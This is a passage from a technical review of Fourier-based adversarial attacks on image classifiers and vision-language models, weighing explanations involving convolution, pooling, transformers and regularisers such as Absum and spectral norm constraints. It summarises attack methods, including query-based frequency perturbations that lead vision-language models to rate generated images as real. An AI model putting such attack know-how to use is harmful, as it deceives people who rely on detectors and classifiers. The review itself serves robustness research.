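Zero padding also lets a wave affect the output, even without a ReLU. In the eight-pixel example, padding changes only the last value of the filtered two-cycle cosine, from −2 to −1, but this raises the average from 0 to 0.125. The effect shrinks as the row gets longer, but 24 of the 49 positions in a ResNet-50's last feature maps touch an edge. The cancellation is therefore only approximate in practical networks, even before the ReLU is applied.

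The single Fourier attack also differs from the theorem in colour, because it uses only grey stripes while the theorem allows any colour weighting. Suppose a filter's responses to the same wave in the red, green and blue channels are the complex numbers r, g and b. Grey stripes produce an output proportional to |r + g + b|. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker could use every channel at full strength and align the phases of the three responses, which gives |r| + |g| + |b|.

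Grey stripes cancel in a filter that subtracts green from red, but stripes that are lighter in red where they are darker in green produce twice the output of either colour alone. A dark spot on one of Tsuzuku and Sato's heat maps therefore doesn't prove that the network is insensitive to that frequency, because it might still react to tinted stripes. Yin and colleagues cover more cases by choosing each channel's sign at random. Apart from an overall reversal, three channels allow four combinations of signs, and only one is grey. Their error rates average over the four, so they don't show the effect of the worst colouring either.

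### Whether max pooling protects a network

Tsuzuku and Sato credit max pooling for the lower fool ratios of LeNet and DenseNet. If this were the main reason, networks with max pooling should generally have lower fool ratios. The table compares the standard designs with the ratios for a single wave at 10/255:

| Network | Max pooling in the standard design | Fool ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | None | 82.3% |
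| VGG, CIFAR-10 | After each group of layers | 72.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | After each convolution, in Tsuzuku and Sato's version | 63.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | None | 50.7% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Five layers | 49.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | One layer | 38.7% |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | One layer | 36.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | Several layers | 34.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the easiest and the hardest network to fool both lack max pooling. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* specifies average pooling between the dense blocks for every dataset except ImageNet. Tsuzuku and Sato used 100 layers and a growth rate of 12, which matches one of that paper's configurations. Unless they changed the pooling, their explanation based on max pooling can't apply to their DenseNet.

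*Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020) lists one max-pooling layer near the start of DenseNet for ImageNet, followed by three average-pooling layers and a global average. DenseNet takes its first convolution and max-pooling layer from ResNet, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, and the two networks' fool ratios differ by only two percentage points. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet both use max pooling repeatedly, but they have the highest and lowest fool ratios.

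Random noise on CIFAR-10 also changed fewer labels for LeNet and DenseNet than for the other two networks, so some of their advantage may be a lower sensitivity to perturbations in general. DenseNet's advantage also doesn't hold on every dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, a single wave changed 56.9% of DenseNet's labels and 48.1% of Wide ResNet's.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that max pooling protects against waves. For two values,

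max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2.

The first term is average pooling. The second is never negative, so the stripes' contributions to it can't cancel when averaged. If a row alternates between 1 and −1, averaging each pair gives 0 everywhere and removes the stripes, while taking the maximum gives 1 everywhere, which global averaging preserves. Max pooling mixes frequencies, as Tsuzuku and Sato argue, but this mixing can carry a wave to the output instead of weakening it.

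### Disturbing the hidden layers

Tsuzuku and Sato expect only that some waves will strongly disturb a network's hidden layers. Global averaging is therefore a weaker objection, because ReLUs and max pooling can turn an early-layer disturbance into one that survives the average. The claim is also harder to test, since a large change in a hidden layer may have little effect on the class scores.

Yin and colleagues measured these disturbances directly. Let z(X) be the output of a chosen layer for the image X, and X′ the same image with the wave (i, j) added. They computed the distance

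‖z(X) − z(X′)‖

and averaged it over many test images. Repeating this for every frequency gives a heat map of the layer. They made maps for five Wide ResNets, which had the same design but different training, and for five stages of each network: the first convolution, the three groups of residual layers and the class scores. Beside them, they placed the usual heat map of error rates.

The first of these stages comes closest to the linear analysis. Adding a given wave changes the output of a convolution by the same amount for every image, apart from clipping, so the map for this stage shows how strongly the learned filters respond to each wave. Comparing it with the later maps can reveal whether the first layer determines the sensitive frequencies or they emerge deeper in the network. Yin and colleagues present the maps as pictures and don't calculate how well any layer's map predicts the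 errors. The distance also ignores the direction of the change, so two waves can change a layer's output by the same distance while only one pushes the image towards another class.

Khrulkov and Oseledets provide numbers for a related question. For each of their patterns, they compared the singular value, which measures how much it disturbs its hidden layer, with the fool ratio. These are their results for VGG-19, from the earliest layer to the latest:

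| Layer | Singular value | Fool ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 785 | 60% |
| Third block, first convolution | 1,275 | 33% |
| Third block, second convolution | 1,601 | 50% |
| Third block, third convolution | 3,064 | 52% |

The pattern with the smallest singular value fooled the network most often. Singular values and fool ratios corresponded more closely across networks, since ResNet-50 generally had much smaller singular values than the VGG networks and a lower maximum fool ratio. Neither comparison is a reliable test, because layers differ in the number and scale of their outputs, so a disturbance of 1,000 may be large in one layer and ordinary in another. Comparing different waves within the same layer would avoid this problem. Yin and colleagues' method produces the measurements needed for this, but they don't report the correlation between a wave's effect on a layer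 and the error rate it causes.

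## What happens when the architecture or the filters are changed

If convolution causes the weakness, a network without convolution should not have it. A convolutional network that responds more evenly to all frequencies should also be harder to fool with a single wave. Researchers have tried both changes, but changing the architecture usually alters several other things too.

### A network without convolution

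Tsuzuku and Sato trained a multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units each, on their five small-image datasets. They drew its Fourier heat maps the same way as for the convolutional networks. In most cases, the maps had no bright patches, which they took as support for their analysis.

LeNet, which is also shallow, is the closest convolutional counterpart to the perceptron. Tsuzuku and Sato trained both networks for 50 epochs with the same learning rates, weight decay and batch size. A wave at 10/255 still changed 63.3% of LeNet's labels on CIFAR-10, so the contrast with the perceptron doesn't depend on great depth or a different training schedule.

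Differences in accuracy could confound the comparison between fully connected and convolutional networks. Fully connected networks are usually much less accurate on colour photographs, and Tsuzuku and Sato give no accuracy for theirs. A network that fits the data loosely may have wider decision margins, in which case any faint pattern would change fewer labels, although low accuracy doesn't lower the fool ratio directly. Comparing each wave with random noise of the same size would partly correct for this, but Tsuzuku and Sato report noise results only for the convolutional networks.

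The perceptron was tested only with waves and single pixels, which may not be the directions it is most sensitive to. Suppose a linear network stretches one pattern by a factor of 10 and everything at right angles to it by a factor of 1. If the pattern is a single wave, it produces a bright point on the heat map. If the pattern is an even mixture of 100 waves, the network stretches each of those waves by only 1.41, so the map looks dim even though the network is just as sensitive to the mixture as it would be to the single wave.

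The comparison is therefore better evidence about the form of the sensitive directions than about how fragile each kind of network is. To compare their fragility, researchers could compute a universal pattern from the perceptron's own weights, for example with Khrulkov and Oseledets's power method, and check whether it fools the perceptron as often as the best wave fools LeNet.

Tsuzuku and Sato suggest using heat maps to choose networks that are vulnerable to different frequencies, then combining their outputs in an ensemble. These networks would probably need quite different architectures, since one wave fooled all four ImageNet networks in their paper.

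### A vision transformer and a larger convolutional network

A standard vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses the same linear map to convert each patch into a list of numbers. Its self-attention layers then mix information between patches, using weights that depend on the patches' content.

Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, compared a large vision transformer, ViT-L/16, with two convolutional networks. One was a ResNet-50 and the other came from BiT (Big Transfer), a family of scaled-up ResNets. The transformer and BiT had both learned from ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection, before fine-tuning on ImageNet. Following Yin and colleagues' method, Paul and Chen added waves of different frequencies to 1,000 random ImageNet images and recorded an error rate for each wave:

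| | ResNet-50 | BiT | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 26 million | 388 million | 305 million |
| Error rate, 10th percentile of waves | 21.8% | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| Error rate, median wave | 40.4% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Error rate, 95th percentile of waves | 63.6% | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The figures in the table can't be ordinary error rates, because in another experiment the transformer misclassified 17% of 1,000 unaltered ImageNet images, more than the 15.1% in the table for one of the most harmful waves. BiT's 21% error on unaltered images is also higher than its figure for the median wave. The ranking of the three networks is probably right, but the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

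Structure alone doesn't easily explain why BiT was much harder to fool than a ResNet-50. Both are convolutional networks, and the linear analysis gives them the same candidate waves. Paul and Chen suggest that BiT's larger pretraining dataset and wider layers may be responsible. Their comparison can't separate these causes, because this BiT also has twice as many layers, about 15 times as many parameters and a different kind of normalisation. Elsewhere in the paper they list a smaller BiT with almost exactly as many parameters as a ResNet-50, and including it in the Fourier test would have come much closer to isolating the effect of pretraining.

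The transformer did even better than BiT, with similar pretraining and fewer parameters. The architecture may explain this, but the two models also used different optimisers, and only the transformer used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

The linear analysis may explain why single waves would be less harmful to a transformer, although Paul and Chen don't test this inference. Applying the same linear map to each 16 × 16 patch is a convolution with stride 16. On a 224-pixel image, this layer makes waves indistinguishable if their frequencies differ by multiples of 14, so the waves form groups of 256. The input that the layer amplifies most can be a 16 × 16 tile repeated across the image, which combines all 256 waves in a group. The best single wave is then guaranteed to have only at least one sixteenth of the tile's effect, compared with at least half in a layer with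 stride 2.

Self-attention may also matter. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter, progressively weakening fine components in deeper layers. But self-attention mixes patches, not individual pixels, so this filtering doesn't protect against all fine stripes. For example, vertical stripes with 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image complete exactly one cycle in every patch. They add the same values to each patch, and averaging across patches would leave that change intact.

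### The frequencies that harm transformers

A transformer that resists one kind of perturbation may be more vulnerable to another. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) compares three attacks. The pixel attack changes pixel values directly, the magnitude attack rescales the waves already in the image, and the phase attack shifts their positions. All three use the network's gradients to find a separate perturbation for each image, balancing the damage it does against its size.

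The pixel attack was the most effective against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and the phase attack was the most effective against two ViTs and a Swin transformer. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers resisted the pixel attack at least as well as the ResNets but were more vulnerable to the phase and magnitude attacks. Kim and colleagues measured distortion by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a higher number means a fainter change. Above about 45 to 50 decibels, some transformers were as robust as the ResNets to the phase and magnitude attacks. A wave with an amplitude of 10/255 has a ratio of about 31 decibels, so the results for stronger attacks are more relevant to the single Fourier attack.

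The phase attack changed mainly high frequencies when it targeted ResNet-50 and mainly low ones when it targeted the transformers. The version restricted to the highest band was more effective than the unrestricted one against ResNet-50, but it was the least effective version against ViT-B. A phase attack can't add a wave that the image lacks, because shifting a wave by an angle φ adds a component 2 sin(φ/2) times as strong as the original. Photographs are strongest at low frequencies, so the attack has more effect there. This can't fully explain the result for the transformers, since the same attack changed mainly high frequencies on ResNet-50.

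In another test, Kim and colleagues combined the wave strengths of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of the mixtures to the class of the image that supplied the phases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. Both networks almost never assigned a mixture to the class of the image that supplied the strengths. ViT-B therefore seems to depend more than ResNet-50 on where the stripes lie, which a phase attack changes directly.

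Training can override some of these differences. Like the ResNets, DeiT-S was especially vulnerable to the pixel attack. It is a transformer trained partly to imitate the outputs of a convolutional network. A version trained without the convolutional teacher was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers. *FastDINOv2* (2025) provides further evidence from Fourier heat maps of DINOv2, a vision transformer. A training schedule based on image frequencies reduced errors in the low-to-middle frequency range but increased them in part of the middle-to-high range.

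Krishnamachari and colleagues measured loss gradients and found that a ViT trained on ImageNet was sensitive mainly to middle and high frequencies, while BiT and a ResNet-18 were sensitive across the spectrum, though less so at the highest frequencies. This seems to contradict the idea that transformers are weakest at low frequencies, but the measure gives each frequency ring's share of one network's total sensitivity. A ViT could have a large share at high frequencies and still react less than a ResNet to any particular high-frequency wave.

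### Vision-language models

Several studies have tested how vision-language models respond to different frequencies. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions. For each image and frequency band, they used gradients to find the perturbation that changed CLIP's internal features most. Middle and high frequencies caused much larger changes than low ones. An attack limited to low frequencies needed an ℓ∞ size of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255.

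This looks like the reverse of Kim and colleagues' finding about transformers, but the attacks had different constraints. Band size also matters. If the low-frequency band is a disc with a radius of 30 cycles around zero on a 224-pixel image, it contains only about 2,800 of the 50,176 frequencies, so an attacker limited to it has far fewer waves to combine, even if each one is as harmful as a high-frequency wave. Adding waves one at a time at equal strength would avoid this problem. The InternVL 3 tests in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* come closer to this, because they used equally strong noise in each narrow band and didn't optimise it for each image.

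In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) attacked five models, including versions of Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and BLIP, without using their weights. In one task, a model rated how real an image looked. The attack tried several small high-frequency changes, kept the one that moved the rating furthest in the desired direction, then repeated. It could make models judge generated images as real and real images as generated. In the other task, captioning, changes at middle frequencies made captions shorter and less informative.

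These results show that newer models also respond to changes in frequency content that people barely notice. But Vice and colleagues tuned each perturbation to its image through repeated queries, and Nie and colleagues did so with gradients, whereas a universal attack has to work without such tuning.

### Limiting a layer's strongest response

Changing how a network learns its filters is a more controlled test than replacing the architecture. In *Absum*, Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019) compared ways of restricting the weights while keeping each architecture fixed. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and a smaller convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

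The most direct method is the spectral norm constraint (SNC), which limits a layer's largest singular value. Sedghi and colleagues proposed it to improve accuracy on new images. During training, the method periodically calculates the layer's singular values and lowers any above a chosen threshold to that threshold. In the eight-pixel example with the filter (1, 0, −1), a threshold of 1.41 would reduce the response to the two-cycle wave from 2 to 1.41, so the layer would respond no more strongly to that wave than to the one-cycle and three-cycle waves.

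SNC requires a lot of computation because it decomposes a matrix for every frequency. Even when Kanai and colleagues applied it only once every 100 training steps, an epoch on 32 × 32 images took about ten times as long as with Absum, their own method. They could not time SNC for images wider than 256 pixels.

L1 regularisation is a cheaper alternative that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A filter's response to any wave is a sum of its weights, each multiplied by a complex number of magnitude 1, so it can't exceed

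Σ |h(p)|,

where h(p) is the weight at position p. Reducing this sum limits the response to every wave. But it also pushes every weight towards zero, and a strong penalty prevents the network from fitting the training data. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, has the same drawback. For both methods, accuracy fell sharply when Kanai and colleagues set the penalty strength above 0.1.

### Penalising the sum of a filter's weights

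Absum penalises the absolute value of the sum instead:

|Σ h(p)|.

Positive and negative weights can cancel, so a filter can keep large weights without penalty. Requiring the weights of a 3 × 3 filter to sum to zero leaves eight of the nine free, whereas an L1 penalty is zero only when every weight is zero.

Kanai and colleagues justify this with the ReLUs that precede most convolutions. The L1 limit is based on the worst possible input, which has the same sign as the weight at every position. Inputs that come from a ReLU can't be negative, so they instead consider an input of 1 at every position, which makes the output equal to the sum of the weights.

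This argument doesn't fully work, because an input of 1 everywhere isn't the worst non-negative input. The filter (1, 0, −1) sums to zero, but it outputs 1 when the input is 1 under its positive weight and 0 under its negative one. An attack also depends on the difference between the values with and without the wave, and this difference can be negative even when both values are positive.

Training with Absum adds a correction after each gradient step. Let η be the learning rate, λ the penalty strength and S the sum of the weights in an h × h filter. The correction applies separately to each pair of input and output channels:

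1. If S is greater than h²ηλ, subtract ηλ from every weight.
2. If S is less than −h²ηλ, add ηλ to every weight.
3. Otherwise, subtract S/h² from every weight, which makes the sum exactly zero.

For CIFAR-10, the selected λ was 0.1 and the learning rate started at 0.1. With these values, one step would subtract 0.01 from every weight in a 3 × 3 filter, reducing a sum of 0.9 to 0.81. After ten such steps the sum would be zero, unless the gradient updates raised it again. The correction takes very little computation, and the amount doesn't depend on the image size.

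### Accuracy under the worst wave

Kanai and colleagues tested each network with every possible wave, at an ℓ∞ size of 10/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy, so higher numbers mean a more robust network:

| Training | Clean images | Average over waves | Worst wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 93.5% | 66.6% | 11.7% |
| Weight decay | 94.7% | 69.1% | 11.4% |
| L1 | 93.4% | 66.4% | 15.6% |
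| Absum | 89.7% | 79.1% | 53.9% |
| SNC | 88.4% | 85.6% | 74.0% |

The worst wave reduced the network with weight decay almost to random guessing but lowered the SNC network's accuracy by only about 14 percentage points. On clean images, both defences were about 4 to 6 points less accurate than weight decay or no regularisation.

The table somewhat overstates the advantage of Absum and SNC, because Kanai and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its average accuracy over all waves. When they chose it by accuracy under the worst wave, weight decay reached 20.8% and L1 reached 29.8%, while Absum and SNC stayed the same. They trained only one network per setting, so small differences may be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the very large gap between SNC and the standard methods.

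SNC was also best on CIFAR-100, with 45.1% accuracy under the worst wave, compared with 16.3% for Absum, 9.8% for L1 and 5.2% for weight decay. Absum was best on the other three datasets. On SVHN, for example, it scored 73.7%, compared with 62.9% for SNC and 60.4% for weight decay.

The SNC result supports the structural account because it directly tests one part of it. With the architecture and training images unchanged, limiting the largest frequency responses made the worst wave much less harmful.

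Normalisation may explain why weight decay did so little on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 normalises each channel after a convolution, so scaling all the weights that feed a channel by the same factor barely changes the output. Shrinking the weights evenly therefore has little direct effect on how the network responds to a wave. SNC reduces only the largest singular values, which changes their size relative to the others. This explanation fits the earlier argument that waves are dangerous only when a network responds to them unevenly.

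The constraint also changed which frequencies the networks used. In another test, Kanai and colleagues kept only frequencies within 16 cycles of zero in 32 × 32 images. This removes the corners of the spectrum, about a fifth of all frequencies, which contain fine diagonal patterns. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 47.5% without regularisation, but only from 88.4% to 82.1% with SNC. The networks with weight decay and L1 were also especially vulnerable to waves such as (17, 17), a fine diagonal pattern in the removed corners. An attacker could thus use some of the frequencies that these networks needed for normal images.

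Networks' reliance on fine detail varies between experiments. Krishnamachari and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 lost far less accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an even stricter filter. They had randomly rotated their training images, which can blur fine detail and may have made their network less dependent on it.

When Kanai and colleagues removed the low frequencies instead, the network trained with SNC scored only 12.9%, close to chance for ten classes. The one trained with Absum scored 28.8%, almost the same as the network without regularisation. SNC's robustness on CIFAR-10, like that from noise training, therefore seems to come partly from a shift towards broad patterns. The shift was smaller with Absum.

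### Why the zero frequency might matter for other waves

The sum of a filter's weights is its response at zero frequency, because a constant input multiplies every weight by the same number. Absum therefore directly limits only the response to uniform brightness, so it is surprising that the method also protects against striped patterns.

Because the filters are small, Absum's direct effect extends to the broadest stripes. If the weights of a 3 × 3 filter sum to zero, its response to vertical stripes with one cycle across 32 pixels is at most 0.2 times the sum of its absolute weights. With five cycles, the limit rises to 0.83 times that sum, which is a weak restriction. The filter (1, 0, −1) incurs no penalty because its weights sum to zero, yet it doubles the strength of the wave it responds to most strongly. Absum's direct effect therefore can't explain protection against a pattern as fine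 as (17, 17).

Rectification might explain Absum's effect, although this is an inference that Kanai and colleagues don't test. As shown earlier, a ReLU turns part of any wave into a uniform rise, which is a zero-frequency signal. Filters in the next layer multiply this rise by the sum of their weights, so a filter whose weights sum to zero removes it. Absum could then keep many different waves from reaching the final averages.

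In the eight-pixel example, the filter (1, 0, −1) followed by a ReLU turns a two-cycle cosine into 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, which averages 0.5. If the next filter is (¼, ½, ¼), whose weights add up to 1, the average stays at 0.5. If the next filter is another (1, 0, −1), the output is −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, which averages zero, but the next ReLU sets the negative values to zero and brings the average back to 0.5.

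Removing the uniform rise once is therefore not enough, because later ReLUs can recreate it from the remaining stripes. They might recreate less of it on a photograph. When stripes are faint compared with the values already in a feature map, the rise is proportional to the square of their amplitude, so stripes that weaken from layer to layer would produce much smaller rises.

Skip connections are a further problem because they carry a uniform rise past the filters. In the standard ResNet-18, most of them pass values on unchanged, but three contain 1 × 1 convolutions. The sum of a 1 × 1 filter is its only weight, so Absum pushes these weights towards zero and could reduce the rise that those three connections carry.

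Researchers could test this explanation by adding the same wave to the input images of a network trained with Absum and one trained with weight decay, then measuring how much each channel's average changes. If rectification is the reason, the averages in the deeper layers should change less in the Absum network, even when the first convolution responds equally strongly in both.

### Waves and other adversarial attacks

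Kanai and colleagues also tested whether robustness to waves protects networks against projected gradient descent (PGD). In the direct version, the attacker uses the target's own gradients. In the transferred version, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network with the same design and training settings but different initial weights. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Worst wave, 10/255 | Transferred PGD, 4/255 | Direct PGD, 4/255 |
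|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 11.7% | 15.9% | 0.2% |
| Weight decay | 11.4% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
| L1 | 15.6% | 15.7% | 5.6% |
| Absum | 53.9% | 26.3% | 0.3% |
| SNC | 74.0% | 48.9% | 13.4% |

For direct PGD, they selected the penalty strengths again, and the best one for Absum was almost zero. The stronger penalty that had protected the network against waves evidently didn't help against PGD. SNC used the same threshold for all three tests. It kept 74.0% accuracy under the worst wave at 10/255, but a gradient attack with less than half the ℓ∞ size reduced this to 13.4%, and one at 8/255 reduced it to 0.4%.

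The transferred attacks became less effective on CIFAR-10, and Kanai and colleagues suggest that a shared sensitivity to waves is one reason adversarial attacks transfer between networks. Their SVHN results don't fit this explanation. Absum raised accuracy under the worst wave from 58.5% to 73.7%, but accuracy under transferred PGD was 49.1% with Absum and 46.4% with SNC, compared with 54.4% without regularisation. Shared sensitivity to waves may contribute to transfer on some datasets, but reducing it doesn't reliably prevent transfer.

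Combining Absum with adversarial training raised accuracy on MNIST from 84.9% to 90.8% under direct PGD with an ℓ∞ size of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with a size of 8/255, accuracy was between 48.7% and 49.5% for all five kinds of training, a difference too small to interpret from single runs.

Robustness to waves is much narrower than robustness in general. A single-wave attacker on 32 × 32 images can choose from 1,024 patterns, while a gradient attacker can adjust all 3,072 pixel values separately for every image. A wave with an amplitude of 8/255 is within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, so a network that classifies 49% of images correctly under every perturbation within that limit must classify at least 49% correctly under any such wave. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so accuracy measured with PGD only approximates this guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover stronger waves, such as those with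 an amplitude of 45/255 in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.
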